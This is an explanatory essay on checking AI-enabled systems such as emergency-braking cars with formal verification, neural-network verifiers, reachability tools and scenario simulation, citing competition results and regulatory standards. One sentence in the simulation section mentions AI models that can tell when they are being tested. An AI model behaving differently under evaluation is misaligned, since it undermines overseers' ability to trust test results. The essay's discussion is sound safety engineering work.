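# Checking that an AI system stays trustworthy as its environment changes: formal verification, automated reasoning and simulation

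## What is checked, and what can change

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated requirement in every case the model allows. Chip makers and software companies already use it; *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) names Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. Much of this work relies on automated reasoning, which is the use of software (solvers, model checkers, proof checkers) to find such proofs or check the ones people have written. Over the past decade, researchers have tried to extend these methods to systems with learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds cars in a camera image. Nobody wrote the rules such a network follows, and it works in streets and weather that nobody can fully describe. The streets, the weather and the network can all change after the checking ends, so a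 proof may no longer apply.

### System, environment, requirement

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) describe verification as a task with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a requirement φ. A program called a verifier checks whether S meets φ in E. The environment includes everything outside the system that affects it or that it affects, including people. Wing writes the same relation as E, M ⊨ P, where M is the system, P is the property, and ⊨ means "satisfies". In her example, M is a self-driving car and E is the traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings around it.

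All three inputs are descriptions. The requirement has to be written in a language a machine can check (a formal requirement, or specification). E is a mathematical model or simulation of the world, and S is usually a simplified version of the product. The verifier's result applies only to these descriptions, so somebody has to argue separately that they match the actual car and road.

A car with automatic emergency braking illustrates what the letters stand for. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) modelled one in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*. A camera feeds images to a neural network that detects obstacles, in this case another car ahead. A controller sets the brakes based on the distance to the obstacle and the car's own speed. Braking changes the distance, which changes the next image and so the next braking decision, so the system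 and its environment form a closed loop. A detection error therefore affects which images the network receives next.

In words, the requirement is that the car always keeps at least a set distance from whatever is in front of it. Dreossi and colleagues write it in signal temporal logic, a language for stating how measured quantities behave over time:

φ = G_[0,T] (dist(t) ≥ τ)

Here dist(t) is the gap at time t, τ is the smallest gap allowed (5 metres in one version of the example), and G, for "globally", means "at every moment from 0 to T". A run in which the gap dips to 4.9 metres for a tenth of a second violates φ. The system satisfies φ only if every run of the model does. The formula deliberately does not mention the camera, because a minimum gap is easy to state, while nobody has a good formal definition of "recognises a car" in terms of pixels.

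### What each answer entitles one to believe

If the verifier returns yes, we can believe that the car keeps its distance in every run that S and E allow, including runs that no engineer imagined. The result does not cover situations that E leaves out. Some tools also attach a proof, or certificate, to the result.

When the answer is no, it usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the model in which the gap falls below τ. This is often more useful to engineers than a yes, because it shows what needs fixing. But a counterexample can mislead, because engineers tend to include more behaviour in E than is possible in the world. It may then depend on the car ahead doing something no car can do.

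Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, list true, false and "unknown" as the possible outputs of a neural network verifier. *FAME* (2026) explains how "unknown" arises. Many verifiers compute loose bounds that are certain to enclose a network's outputs, rather than the exact range. If the bounds satisfy the requirement, so does the network. If they do not, the verifier may return "unknown", because the network could still satisfy the requirement and the bounds could be too loose to show it. An "unknown" result is therefore not evidence that the network is safe or unsafe.

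The remaining kind of answer is a probability bound. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) imagine a regulator who demands that a car never get closer than x metres to the one in front in at least y% of cases, with confidence z. To show this, engineers assign a probability to each situation in E, draw runs at random from that distribution and count the failures. A system that failed once in a thousand runs on average would complete 3,000 independent runs without a failure slightly less than 5% of the time, so engineers who see no failures in 3,000 runs can put the failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. This rate is an average over the situations in E, weighted by their probabilities. The bound could therefore hold even if the car failed every time a motorcycle sat between two lorries, provided that scene was rare enough in E.

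### All the cases, or some of them

A simulation run tests one case, and the number of possible cases depends mostly on the camera. Dreossi and colleagues calculate that a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power 1,800,000 different values, a number with over four million digits. Most of those images are noise that a camera would never record on a road, but the rest are still far too many to test. A proof reasons about whole sets of cases at once, so it doesn't need to test each one.

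Proof is not always possible. Dreossi and colleagues argue that one cannot expect to prove correctness for models with strongly non-linear dynamics and black-box parts, so they search for failures instead. Seshia and colleagues point to a limit that applies even to much simpler models, such as linear hybrid systems, which combine on-off switching with motion that follows linear laws. Whether such a system can ever reach a given state is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. Researchers can restrict themselves to problems that algorithms can handle, accept that some questions will get no answer, or accept answers that are sometimes wrong.

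That last option is unsound. A method is sound if it never declares a requirement met when, in the model, it is not. A complete method declares every requirement met that really is met. Neither property is worth much alone. A verifier that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Szász and colleagues describe a search for bad inputs that returns "true" whenever it finds none. The search is complete because it will find no bad input where none exists, but it is unsound because it may have missed one. Concluding that a system is safe because a simulation campaign found no failures is unsound for the same reason. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, accordingly judge testing and simulation insufficient on their own to ensure that autonomous robots behave correctly. The probability bound is a more careful conclusion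 to draw from a campaign without failures.

The words "in the model" matter in that definition because most verifiers assume a network computes with exact real numbers, while the chip in the car rounds. Szász and colleagues note that in double-precision arithmetic with downward rounding, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes to 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1. They prove that a verifier can be sound for the exact network and unsound for the deployed one, and they built networks to exploit this difference. A bug in a verifier's code can also make it unsound even if its method is sound in theory, which is why *SoundnessBench* (2024) exists.

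### Three kinds of change

The US regulation *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, published in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), is a legal version of φ. It requires a car to warn its driver and then brake by itself so that it does not hit the vehicle ahead. It also fixes the environment E for the lead-vehicle tests, which take place in daylight, on dry and even pavement with a peak friction coefficient of 1.02, at 0 to 40 °C, without rain or fog, and never straight towards a low sun. A pass is therefore evidence about φ in that E. Current cars still have difficulty meeting the standard. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed in November 2026 to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September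 2031, citing tests in which systems struggled at high speed and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary.

A little physics shows how a car that meets φ can stop meeting it. A car at speed v that brakes as hard as friction μ permits needs v²/(2μg) metres to stop, where g is the acceleration of gravity. If the car ahead is stationary, and one ignores all delays, the network has to detect it at a distance d with

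d ≥ τ + v²/(2μg).

At 80 km/h on the test surface, the stopping distance is about 25 metres, so with τ at 5 metres the network must detect the car from at least 30 metres away. If, for illustration, it reliably detects the car from 45 metres, there is a margin of 15 metres, which can shrink in quite different ways.

In fog, the images no longer resemble those in the training data, a mismatch called distribution shift, and d shrinks. If it falls to 25 metres, the car stops too late. NHTSA has been investigating a similar problem in Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system, FSD, since October 2024. The question is whether FSD fails to detect that reduced visibility has degraded its performance and to warn the driver. The agency has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, with nine incidents on file, one of them fatal. Just Auto quotes the regulator as saying that in several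 of the crashes the system "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path." The investigation is still open and does not establish a defect. A 2026 information request from NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common.

On a wet road the environment itself behaves differently. If friction halves, the stopping distance doubles to about 49 metres, so the network would have to detect the car ahead from 54 metres. It still detects it from only 45, so the car violates φ even though every component does what its designers promised. Other drivers can also cause a violation. In the eCFR Standard No. 127 tests with a braking lead vehicle, that vehicle brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g, with 12 to 40 metres between the cars. These tests don't cover a driver who brakes harder than that or cuts in at 8 metres.

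The third change is to the system. The manufacturer retrains the camera network on new data, perhaps to fix its trouble with fog, and releases it as a software update. The new network may be better on average and yet detect dark cars only from 25 metres. The old proof is still valid, but it applies to a network that is no longer in the car. Vin and colleagues observe that even small changes from training or fine-tuning a component can invalidate all earlier analysis if that analysis treated the system as a single block. Regulators face this problem too. In its request, NHTSA also seeks to establish how Tesla's updates affected the detection of poor visibility.

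Some changes are easier to notice than others. A manufacturer knows when it has retrained the system. Fog is visible in the camera image, but a slippery surface may not be detectable until the vehicle brakes. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that the requirement can also change, when laws, public attitudes or experience in use alter what people want from the system.

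### Why ordinary certification does not fit

Engineers have traditionally assured a safety-critical product by following a strict standard during development and then testing the result for compliance. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, the US defence research agency's page about its programme on this problem, identifies the underlying assumption that a system does not learn and evolve once deployed. That assumption is sensible for a brake caliper but fails for a camera network, which changes after testing, either by learning on the road or, as in the example, only through updates, so the test report soon describes an earlier system.

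Certifying a system only for the conditions in which it is meant to work, its operational design domain, doesn't help much either. Such limits are often good engineering, and many deployed autonomous systems are reliable only within them, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*. But if fog rolls in halfway through a journey, a car certified only for clear weather has to detect that its certificate no longer applies.

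DARPA calls its alternative continual assurance. Engineers assure safety and functional correctness "provisionally at design time", then keep monitoring, updating and evaluating that assurance in operation as the system and its environment evolve. Because the assurance is provisional, a design-time proof becomes a conditional statement, and people or software must keep checking the condition for as long as the car is in use.

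In July 2016, Seshia and colleagues first published a list of five challenges that shows how far the field was from that goal. The first is that the environment is hard to model. In rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to name all the relevant variables, and a model broad enough to be safe produces too many false alarms. The second is that formal requirements are hard to write for tasks such as telling humans from other objects. The third is that systems that learn are hard to model even after training stops, and verification must either allow for later changes or be repeated as they happen. The fourth is that solvers and simulators mostly give yes-or-no answers, while these systems often need numerical ones, and the problems to be solved are far larger. The fifth is correct-by-construction design, which would build a learned component to meet its requirement from the start and settle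 how much of the assurance belongs to design and how much to operation. Ten years later, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* still lists change, learning and specification among the open problems.

### Where assurance might come from

Researchers disagree about which part of this to work on. Some would prove φ before the car goes on sale, accepting simpler models to make the proof possible. Others think those models are too simple for a proof about them to be worthwhile, and would rather search for failures in a detailed simulator. The two approaches can be combined by proving what one can about the controller and the brakes and sampling the camera's behaviour. All of this happens before deployment. Another approach is to repeat the verification while the car drives, using the conditions it meets. A further option is to leave the network unverified and add a small, verified safeguard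 that overrides it when it is about to do something unsafe.

The most ambitious proposals would extend such guarantees from braking systems to advanced AI in general. Sceptics reply that nobody can write a credible E or φ for such systems, and that the same effort would improve safety more elsewhere. Much of the disagreement is about whether the models match reality and how much of a guarantee remains after someone changes the system.

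## Proving safety before deployment

Suppose the car brakes too late only when the gap is between 31.2 and 31.3 metres, its own speed is just under 80 km/h and the car ahead has already begun to slow. Engineers could test for years without trying that combination. A proof that the car always brakes in time must cover every gap and speed in the model, so it cannot succeed if the model contains this fault. When an attempted proof fails, the engineers know to look for a fault before anybody has driven the car.

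That is the main argument for proof at design time, and it applies especially to neural networks, which do have pockets like this. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a well-known experiment in which a successfully trained network misclassified an image after Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered it so slightly that people could hardly see the change.

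A deliberate search may also miss the inputs that make a network fail. SoundnessBench, a set of test problems for verifiers, contains small networks with planted counterexamples. The usual search, which follows the network's gradients towards a violation, tends to miss them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, used these networks in their annual contest between verifiers. An engineer who took a failed search as evidence of safety would have been wrong on every planted problem, because each had a violation.

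### Turning a network into a question for a solver

Most of the networks that verifiers handle consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so positive values pass through and negative ones become zero. Once we fix which units are on (z positive) and which are off, the network is a linear function, and a linear-programming solver can quickly check a linear claim about it. But n units have up to 2^n on-off patterns, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10^90, too many to check one by one.

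A verifier usually searches for an allowed input that violates the requirement. It combines the limits on the inputs, the network's equations and the negation of the requirement, and looks for an input that satisfies all three. If it proves that none exists, the requirement holds.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, made it practical to verify neural networks of a useful size. It extends the simplex algorithm, a method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats each unit's input and output as two separate variables. It lets these pairs violate the ReLU rule while simplex works on the linear constraints, then repairs them one by one. If a pair keeps violating the rule, Reluplex splits the problem into an "on" case, where the output equals the input, and an "off" case, where the output is zero. Many units never need a split, so the solver checks only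 a tiny fraction of the possible on/off combinations.

The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The version tested uses 45 small networks to give turn advice. Each network has 300 units in six layers. It takes five numbers that describe the encounter and returns five scores, and the lowest score determines the advice. One of the ten properties forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The same 186 questions are now a routine part of the contest, where Kaulen and colleagues allow 116 seconds for each.

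Better solvers will not remove the difficulty completely. Sasaki and colleagues note that neural network verification is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Verification is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each input lies between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For a clause such as "a or b or not c", the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when true-or-false inputs make the clause fail and 0 when they satisfy it. To rule out values in between, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero only if x is 0 or 1. The network adds up the terms of each kind, and both sums can be zero only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that any program can. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU problems in the contest use this kind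 of construction, with up to 100 variables. Because he knows the answer to each puzzle in advance, he can catch a verifier that gets it wrong.

### Bounds first, then branches

Newer tools put off splitting for as long as they can, by computing bounds. A small example is enough to see how. Let x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, let

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1),

and let the claim be that y ≤ 1.5.

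The crudest method passes intervals through the network. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second unit does too, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the verifier cannot prove the claim, although it is true. The method ignores that both units depend on the same two inputs, so it allows both to output 1 at once, which would require each input to exceed the other.

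Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 fixes this. Where x1 ≥ x2, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs x1 − x2, which is at most 1. Where x1 < x2, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1, which is below the limit in the claim.

Tighter bounds can sometimes save the split. A method called CROWN, and the tools that grew out of it, bound each unit with straight lines in place of constants. If z can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, then

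ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2. Substituting x1 − x2 for z in one unit and x2 − x1 in the other, then adding the two bounds, cancels the x's and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. The straight line leaves some slack above the bend in the ReLU function. The slack does no harm in this example, but in a deep network it builds up from layer to layer until the bounds are too loose to prove the claim and the verifier has to split.

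Branch and bound combines bounding with splitting. The verifier bounds the whole problem, and if the result is too loose, it splits the problem at one unit and bounds each half. If there are few inputs, it can split an input range instead. It discards every piece it has proved and splits the others again. For ReLU networks, this eventually gives a definite answer, but it may take far too long. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on this method and compute the bounds on graphics processors.

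The number of splits depends on how many units are unstable, meaning that the bounds leave open whether they are on or off. That count depends partly on how the network is written. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove. A timeout is therefore weak evidence about how a network behaves.

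### Closing the loop

Bounds on a network's output are not enough to prove that a car keeps its distance, because the network and the car form a closed loop in which each output affects later inputs. Tools therefore compute a reachable set, which contains all the states the loop can enter from given starting states within a given time. In practice, they compute a somewhat larger set that is certain to contain the reachable set.

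These tools work in rounds, one for each command. The tool starts with a set of states, such as a box of possible gaps and speeds, and bounds the network's output over that set. It then uses the equations of motion to bound the states the cars could reach, under any command in that range, until the next command is due. (Engineers call the system under control, here the two cars and the road, the plant.) If the requirement holds throughout the round, the final set becomes the starting set for the next round. For a controller that issues a command every 0.1 seconds, the tool needs 50 rounds to cover 5 seconds.

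Errors build up from round to round, sometimes very fast. Suppose a state x starts between −1 and 1, and in each round the controller sends u = −x/2 and the plant moves to x + u. The true x halves every round, so after ten rounds it lies within 0.001 of zero. A tool that bounds x and u separately computes that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so x + u lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Its bounds grow by half every round and reach almost ±58 after ten. They are sound, since they contain the true states, but they are too loose to prove that x stays small.

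The tool ignores the dependence of u on x, just as the interval method ignored the shared inputs in the earlier example, and similar remedies help. Tools can carry formulas forward instead of boxes. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, which are sets described by a polynomial in shared parameters. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant, each a polynomial plus a small interval that contains the remaining error. Tools can also split the starting set into pieces and analyze each separately, as CROWN-Reach did for a quadrotor with 1,024 pieces.

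### Cruise control and eleven other loops

Sasaki and colleagues ran these tools on 12 benchmark systems in 2026, and one of them is close to the braking car. It is an adaptive cruise controller, a network with five layers of 20 neurons each. The network receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and every 0.1 seconds it outputs an acceleration command. At the start the lead car is 79 to 100 metres ahead, travelling at about 32 metres per second, and it suddenly slows with a commanded acceleration of −2. For the next 5 seconds the requirement is

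D ≥ 10 + 1.4v,

where D is the gap in metres and v is the following car's speed in metres per second. At the starting speed of 30 that means a gap of 52 metres.

All four tools proved, in between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds, that within the model no combination of the allowed starting positions and speeds leads to a breach of the required distance. This requirement is fairly easy to meet, though. By the benchmark's equations, a following car that simply held its speed would still be about 67 metres behind the lead car after 5 seconds, about 15 metres more than it needs. So the proof mainly rules out the network doing worse than holding its speed, for example by speeding up. The lead car also brakes at roughly 0.2 g, which is gentler than the 0.3 to 0.5 g of the US regulatory tests.

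The results for all 12 systems are below, with times in seconds. "Violated" means the tool found a run that breaks the requirement, and a dash means the tool has no entry. An asterisk marks the results of immrax, which assumes the network updates its command continuously, but the benchmarks hold each command until the next one.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax* | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
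| Adaptive cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.12 | proved, 0.49 |
| Cart with rotating weight (3 controllers) | proved, 2.4–9.0 | proved, 2.9–7.1 | 2 proved, 0.04 each | proved, 0.12–66 |
| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | – | proved, 7.1 |
| Vertical collision avoidance, simplified | 3 cases proved, 5 violated, under 0.3 each | 3 proved, 5 violated, under 0.4 each | – | 2 proved, 2 violated, under 0.03 each |
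| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.65 | violated, 0.03 | proved, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | proved, 67 | – | proved, 825 |
| Double pendulum, more robust controller | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | – | violated, 0.39 |
| Airplane | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | – | violated, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | conflicting entries, 0.92 | proved, 7.2 |
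| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | – | not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 33 | proved, 7.6 |
| Cart-pole | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 | unknown | – | – |

At least one tool reached a definite answer on ten of the twelve problems, counting the collision-avoidance system, which the tools checked only in simplified form. Its full requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools fixed one choice per step to make the problem manageable. Violations can be quick to find. When JuliaReach started the airplane from the highest allowed value of every variable, the requirement failed within seven control steps. CORA first looks for a violation by simulation, then confirms that run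 with reachability analysis, because a simulation can be numerically wrong.

In the two remaining systems, the error grows as described above. The cart-pole controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds. CORA verified it only after shrinking the starting range of each of four variables to 40% of its width, which leaves under 3% of the original volume. In the docking task, CORA's simulations looked stable, but the set it computed grew enormously. JuliaReach could verify that task only after halving the range of starting speeds.

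For the single pendulum, three tools proved the requirement and immrax found a violation. Both results are correct, because the controller works if it holds each command for 0.05 seconds and fails if it updates continuously. The pendulum's equations were the same in both cases, so only the timing of the commands changed the result. For attitude control, the results table marks immrax's entry as a violation, but the text describes it as a proof.

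Progress on these loops has been slow. The organisers reused the 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the set of solved problems hardly changed, although JuliaReach cut its time on one double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The navigation task suggests that training a network with verification in mind can make it easier to verify. Its robust controller learned from whole sets of states at a time, while the standard one learned from single points. CORA took 412 seconds on the standard controller and 2.3 seconds on the robust one.

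### Larger networks, without the loop

Most problems in VNN-COMP, the contest that Kaulen and colleagues describe, leave out the plant and concern networks on their own, which allows for bigger networks. In 2025 the networks ranged from about 100 parameters, in the smallest of Manino's logic puzzles, to 138 million, in the image classifier VGG-16. Many of the properties concern robustness, meaning that a label must not change when every pixel changes by a small amount. Others are closer to engineering rules. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component, and the estimate must move in the right direction when the sensor readings change. Another set of problems concerns how far a network that plans power flows can violate the grid's limits.

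α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 properties and finding violations of 1,082. NeuralSAT settled 2,437, PyRAT 2,092 and CORA 1,872, while NNV managed 1,101. The differences between tools give some idea of how much depends on the algorithm and how little on the network alone.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that α,β-CROWN won the contest again, this time among 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that quickly searches for violations and then computes bounds without branching, came ninth. It finished ahead of four tools that are more elaborate, though each of them entered fewer problem sets. Its author, Konstantin Kaulen, built it partly to find out which benchmarks have become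 too easy.

Kaulen also trained image classifiers with methods meant to make their robustness provable, then gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions. It ran out of time on 2,994, or 5%. He compared one network with a wider version of it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, allowing pixel changes of up to 2/255. The wider network classified more images correctly (85.4% against 83.5%), but the verifier could prove robustness for fewer (60.3% against 66.0%), and timeouts rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. Timeouts rose by more than proofs fell, so the wider network may be just as robust but harder to verify. With larger pixel changes, widening the network made little difference.

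### How often verifiers are wrong

An unsound verifier is worse than a slow one, so a tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains only 10 for a right one. In 2025 the organisers counted 55 incorrect results for SobolBox, 5 for NeuralSAT, 2 for CORA and none for the other four tools. These include cases where a tool reported a violation but failed to supply a valid counterexample, so not all of them are false assurances of safety.

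The organisers then repeated the count under a slightly looser rule, accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to a millionth. Under this rule, 382 of SobolBox's 1,122 verdicts that a property holds became errors, raising its total errors from 55 to 437. Only 2 of PyRAT's 1,074 such verdicts became errors. PyRAT computes bounds that enclose the network's outputs. SobolBox samples inputs, improves on the most extreme results, and reports that a property holds if nothing it found comes near a violation. Its author describes those verdicts as unsound. This is about as direct a comparison of sampling with proof as the contests offer, and proof was much more reliable.

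The comparison is imperfect because the looser rule makes a property that holds by less than a millionth appear violated, and a tool that correctly verified it loses its point. Kaulen and colleagues had also found counterexamples that broke a requirement on one machine but satisfied it on another, because the hardware rounds differently. Szász and colleagues deliberately exploited this gap between exact and rounded arithmetic, but here it arose by accident. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues require a counterexample's input to satisfy the stated conditions exactly. If its output comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers will not use that counterexample to mark another tool wrong. They concede that borderline cases can still depend on the details of the computation.

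Anybody can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the contest has no comparable check when a tool reports that a property holds. If all the tools share a mistake, nobody will notice. This gap became more pressing in 2026, when second place went to vibecheck, a verifier that a team at Stony Brook University had an AI system write over two months, using Anthropic's Claude Code. Vibecheck may well be correct, and second place would be hard to reach with many known errors, given the penalty of 150 points for each. Still, its results depend on code that an AI wrote. The remedy is for verifiers to output proofs that a small, separate program can check, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a longer-term goal for the contest.

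### Cameras and language models

VGG-16's size, 138 million parameters, does not by itself show that these methods can handle vision networks, because the number of inputs and the amount by which they may vary matter as much as the number of parameters. One of the contest's image generators has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. VGG-16 has 150,528 inputs, and the 2026 contest included 18 questions about it, some of which let only a single pixel change.

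The permitted changes are usually tiny. In MetaRoom, a set of problems about robots recognising objects indoors, the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 of a degree. For object detection, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the main part of YOLOv2, a well-known detector, with a much smaller network that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. Each image contains 8,112 numbers, compared with 1.8 million for the road camera that Dreossi and colleagues considered. Making a network provable also lowers its accuracy. Kaulen's best CIFAR-10 classifier gets 85% of images right, while ordinary networks have long exceeded 95%.

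Even if such problems were completely solved, a proof that one photograph keeps its label under small pixel changes would cover only that photograph and slight variations of it. It would not cover other photographs, let alone every car the network should detect.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are even harder to verify. In a ReLU network, the bounds loosen only because of the bend in each unit. A transformer also multiplies uncertain quantities by one another and normalises the results, and each of these operations loosens the bounds. The two image transformers in the contest have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, with two and three layers. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component with another that is easier to bound. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The task is to determine whether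 the label stays the same under pixel changes of 1/255. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as either network.

The contest includes safeNLP, a set of language problems about chatbots that must recognise when a user asks whether they are human, and about medical queries where bad advice could do harm. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units sorts those lists into two classes. The proof covers only the small network. Marco Casadio and colleagues generate variations of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains their numerical versions, and use the verifier to check whether every point in the box gets the same label. The proof doesn't apply to wordings that the language model places outside the box. The designers suggest using such verified classifiers as filters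 in front of larger systems, which is sensible but leaves the larger systems unproved.

Defenders of design-time proof can accept most of these criticisms and reply that critics overlook small controllers. A network that decides how hard to brake needs only a few inputs and perhaps a hundred neurons. Its requirement is easy to write down, and an error can kill somebody within seconds. The aircraft networks in ACAS Xu have 13,000 parameters each. For such controllers, the tools can even prove properties of every state in a bounded region, rather than only of those near one example. The contest's cersyve problems involve proofs of this kind for nine control tasks, using networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters that incorporate the equations of motion. Engineers can also easily repeat a proof that takes 3 seconds after they retrain the controller.

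The reply is convincing for the controller itself, and the cruise-control result supports it, but it is less convincing for the car as a whole. The cruise-control network receives the distance to the car ahead as an exact number. In a car that relies on a camera, another network has to estimate that distance from images, and verifiers can currently prove little more about such networks than that they are stable under tiny changes to individual images. A provably correct controller can still fail if it receives the wrong distance. Engineers can partly include the camera in the proof by replacing it with a simpler model of its errors, but they then need testing to measure those errors.

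## Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator can test the camera network as it is, by rendering the images it would receive and moving the cars according to how the controller brakes. Engineers don't need equations for the network or bounds on its outputs, so they can test any network they can run. A larger system only takes longer to simulate. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested one driving policy that used camera images and one that did not. It used the same method for both, although the simulations with vision ran about 15 times slower.

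Treating the system as a black box has other advantages. The test covers the whole system, including the connections between its parts, where O'Kelly and colleagues say flaws routinely occur. It also works when suppliers do not disclose how their parts work. And it does not require anyone to specify which crashes are the car's fault. A proof of safety would need that specification, because other drivers cause some crashes that no policy could prevent, so nobody can prove that a car never crashes. O'Kelly and colleagues doubt that such a specification could ever be complete, and instead estimate how probable a crash is in ordinary traffic.

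Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) object in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that treating the system as a black box obscures how its perception, reasoning and physical behaviour relate to one another. A failed run shows that the car crashed, but somebody still has to find out why. Searching in simulation also assumes that the system behaves in the simulator as it would on the road, which is doubtful for AI models that can tell when they are being tested.

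Engineers may want to find any failure, find the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats these as separate tasks and notes that the probability estimate matters for acceptance and certification. People often confuse the results of the three tasks because they all come from running many simulations.

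### Traffic as a program

All of these tasks need a description of the environment from which a computer can generate situations. If one simply placed a dozen cars at random, some would face sideways and others would overlap. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, describe a programming language for this purpose, the one on which ScenicProver builds. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over what the cars in them do. In the notation of their paper, the braking example could look like this:

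```
model scenic.domains.driving.model

behavior BrakeSuddenly(trigger, strength):
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior()
    interrupt when (distance from self to ego) < trigger:
        take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(strength)

trigger = Range(12, 40)
ego = Car
lead = Car offset by (0, Range(20, 60)),
    with behavior BrakeSuddenly(trigger, Range(0.3, 1))
require (distance from ego to lead) > trigger
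```

`Range(20, 60)` is a number drawn evenly between 20 and 60. The car under test is `ego`, and engineers connect its real software to the simulator separately. The lead car starts 20 to 60 metres ahead and follows its lane. Whenever the gap is smaller than `trigger`, the lead car brakes at 30% to 100% of full force. The program doesn't specify a location, so Scenic picks a random point on the map's roads.

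The last line rules out scenes in which the lead car would brake from the first moment. Scenic enforces such conditions by drawing random scenes until one meets them all. Before drawing, it removes positions that can never work, such as those too close to the edge of the road for a car to fit. Fremont and colleagues report that reasonable scenarios needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds.

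Discarding scenes also changes the probabilities. The program keeps a scene with a 40-metre trigger only half the time, because the starting gap is as likely to be below 40 metres as above it, but it always keeps a scene with a trigger under 20 metres. It therefore produces long triggers less often than its first lines suggest. This hardly matters for finding a failure, but it does matter for stating a failure rate.

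*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes the VerifAI toolkit, which runs such programs. The toolkit samples a scene, sends it to a simulator and checks the resulting run against a requirement in temporal logic. It can sample scenes at random, spread them evenly over the possibilities, or use the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. It searches over only the quantities in the program (here the gap, the trigger, the braking force and the place), and the simulator turns each combination into images. Because the search involves a handful of numbers rather than the 1.8 million in each camera image, the method can handle vision networks that the verifiers cannot handle. However, it can find a failure that depends on something else, such as the colour of the lead car, only if the program or the simulator varies it.

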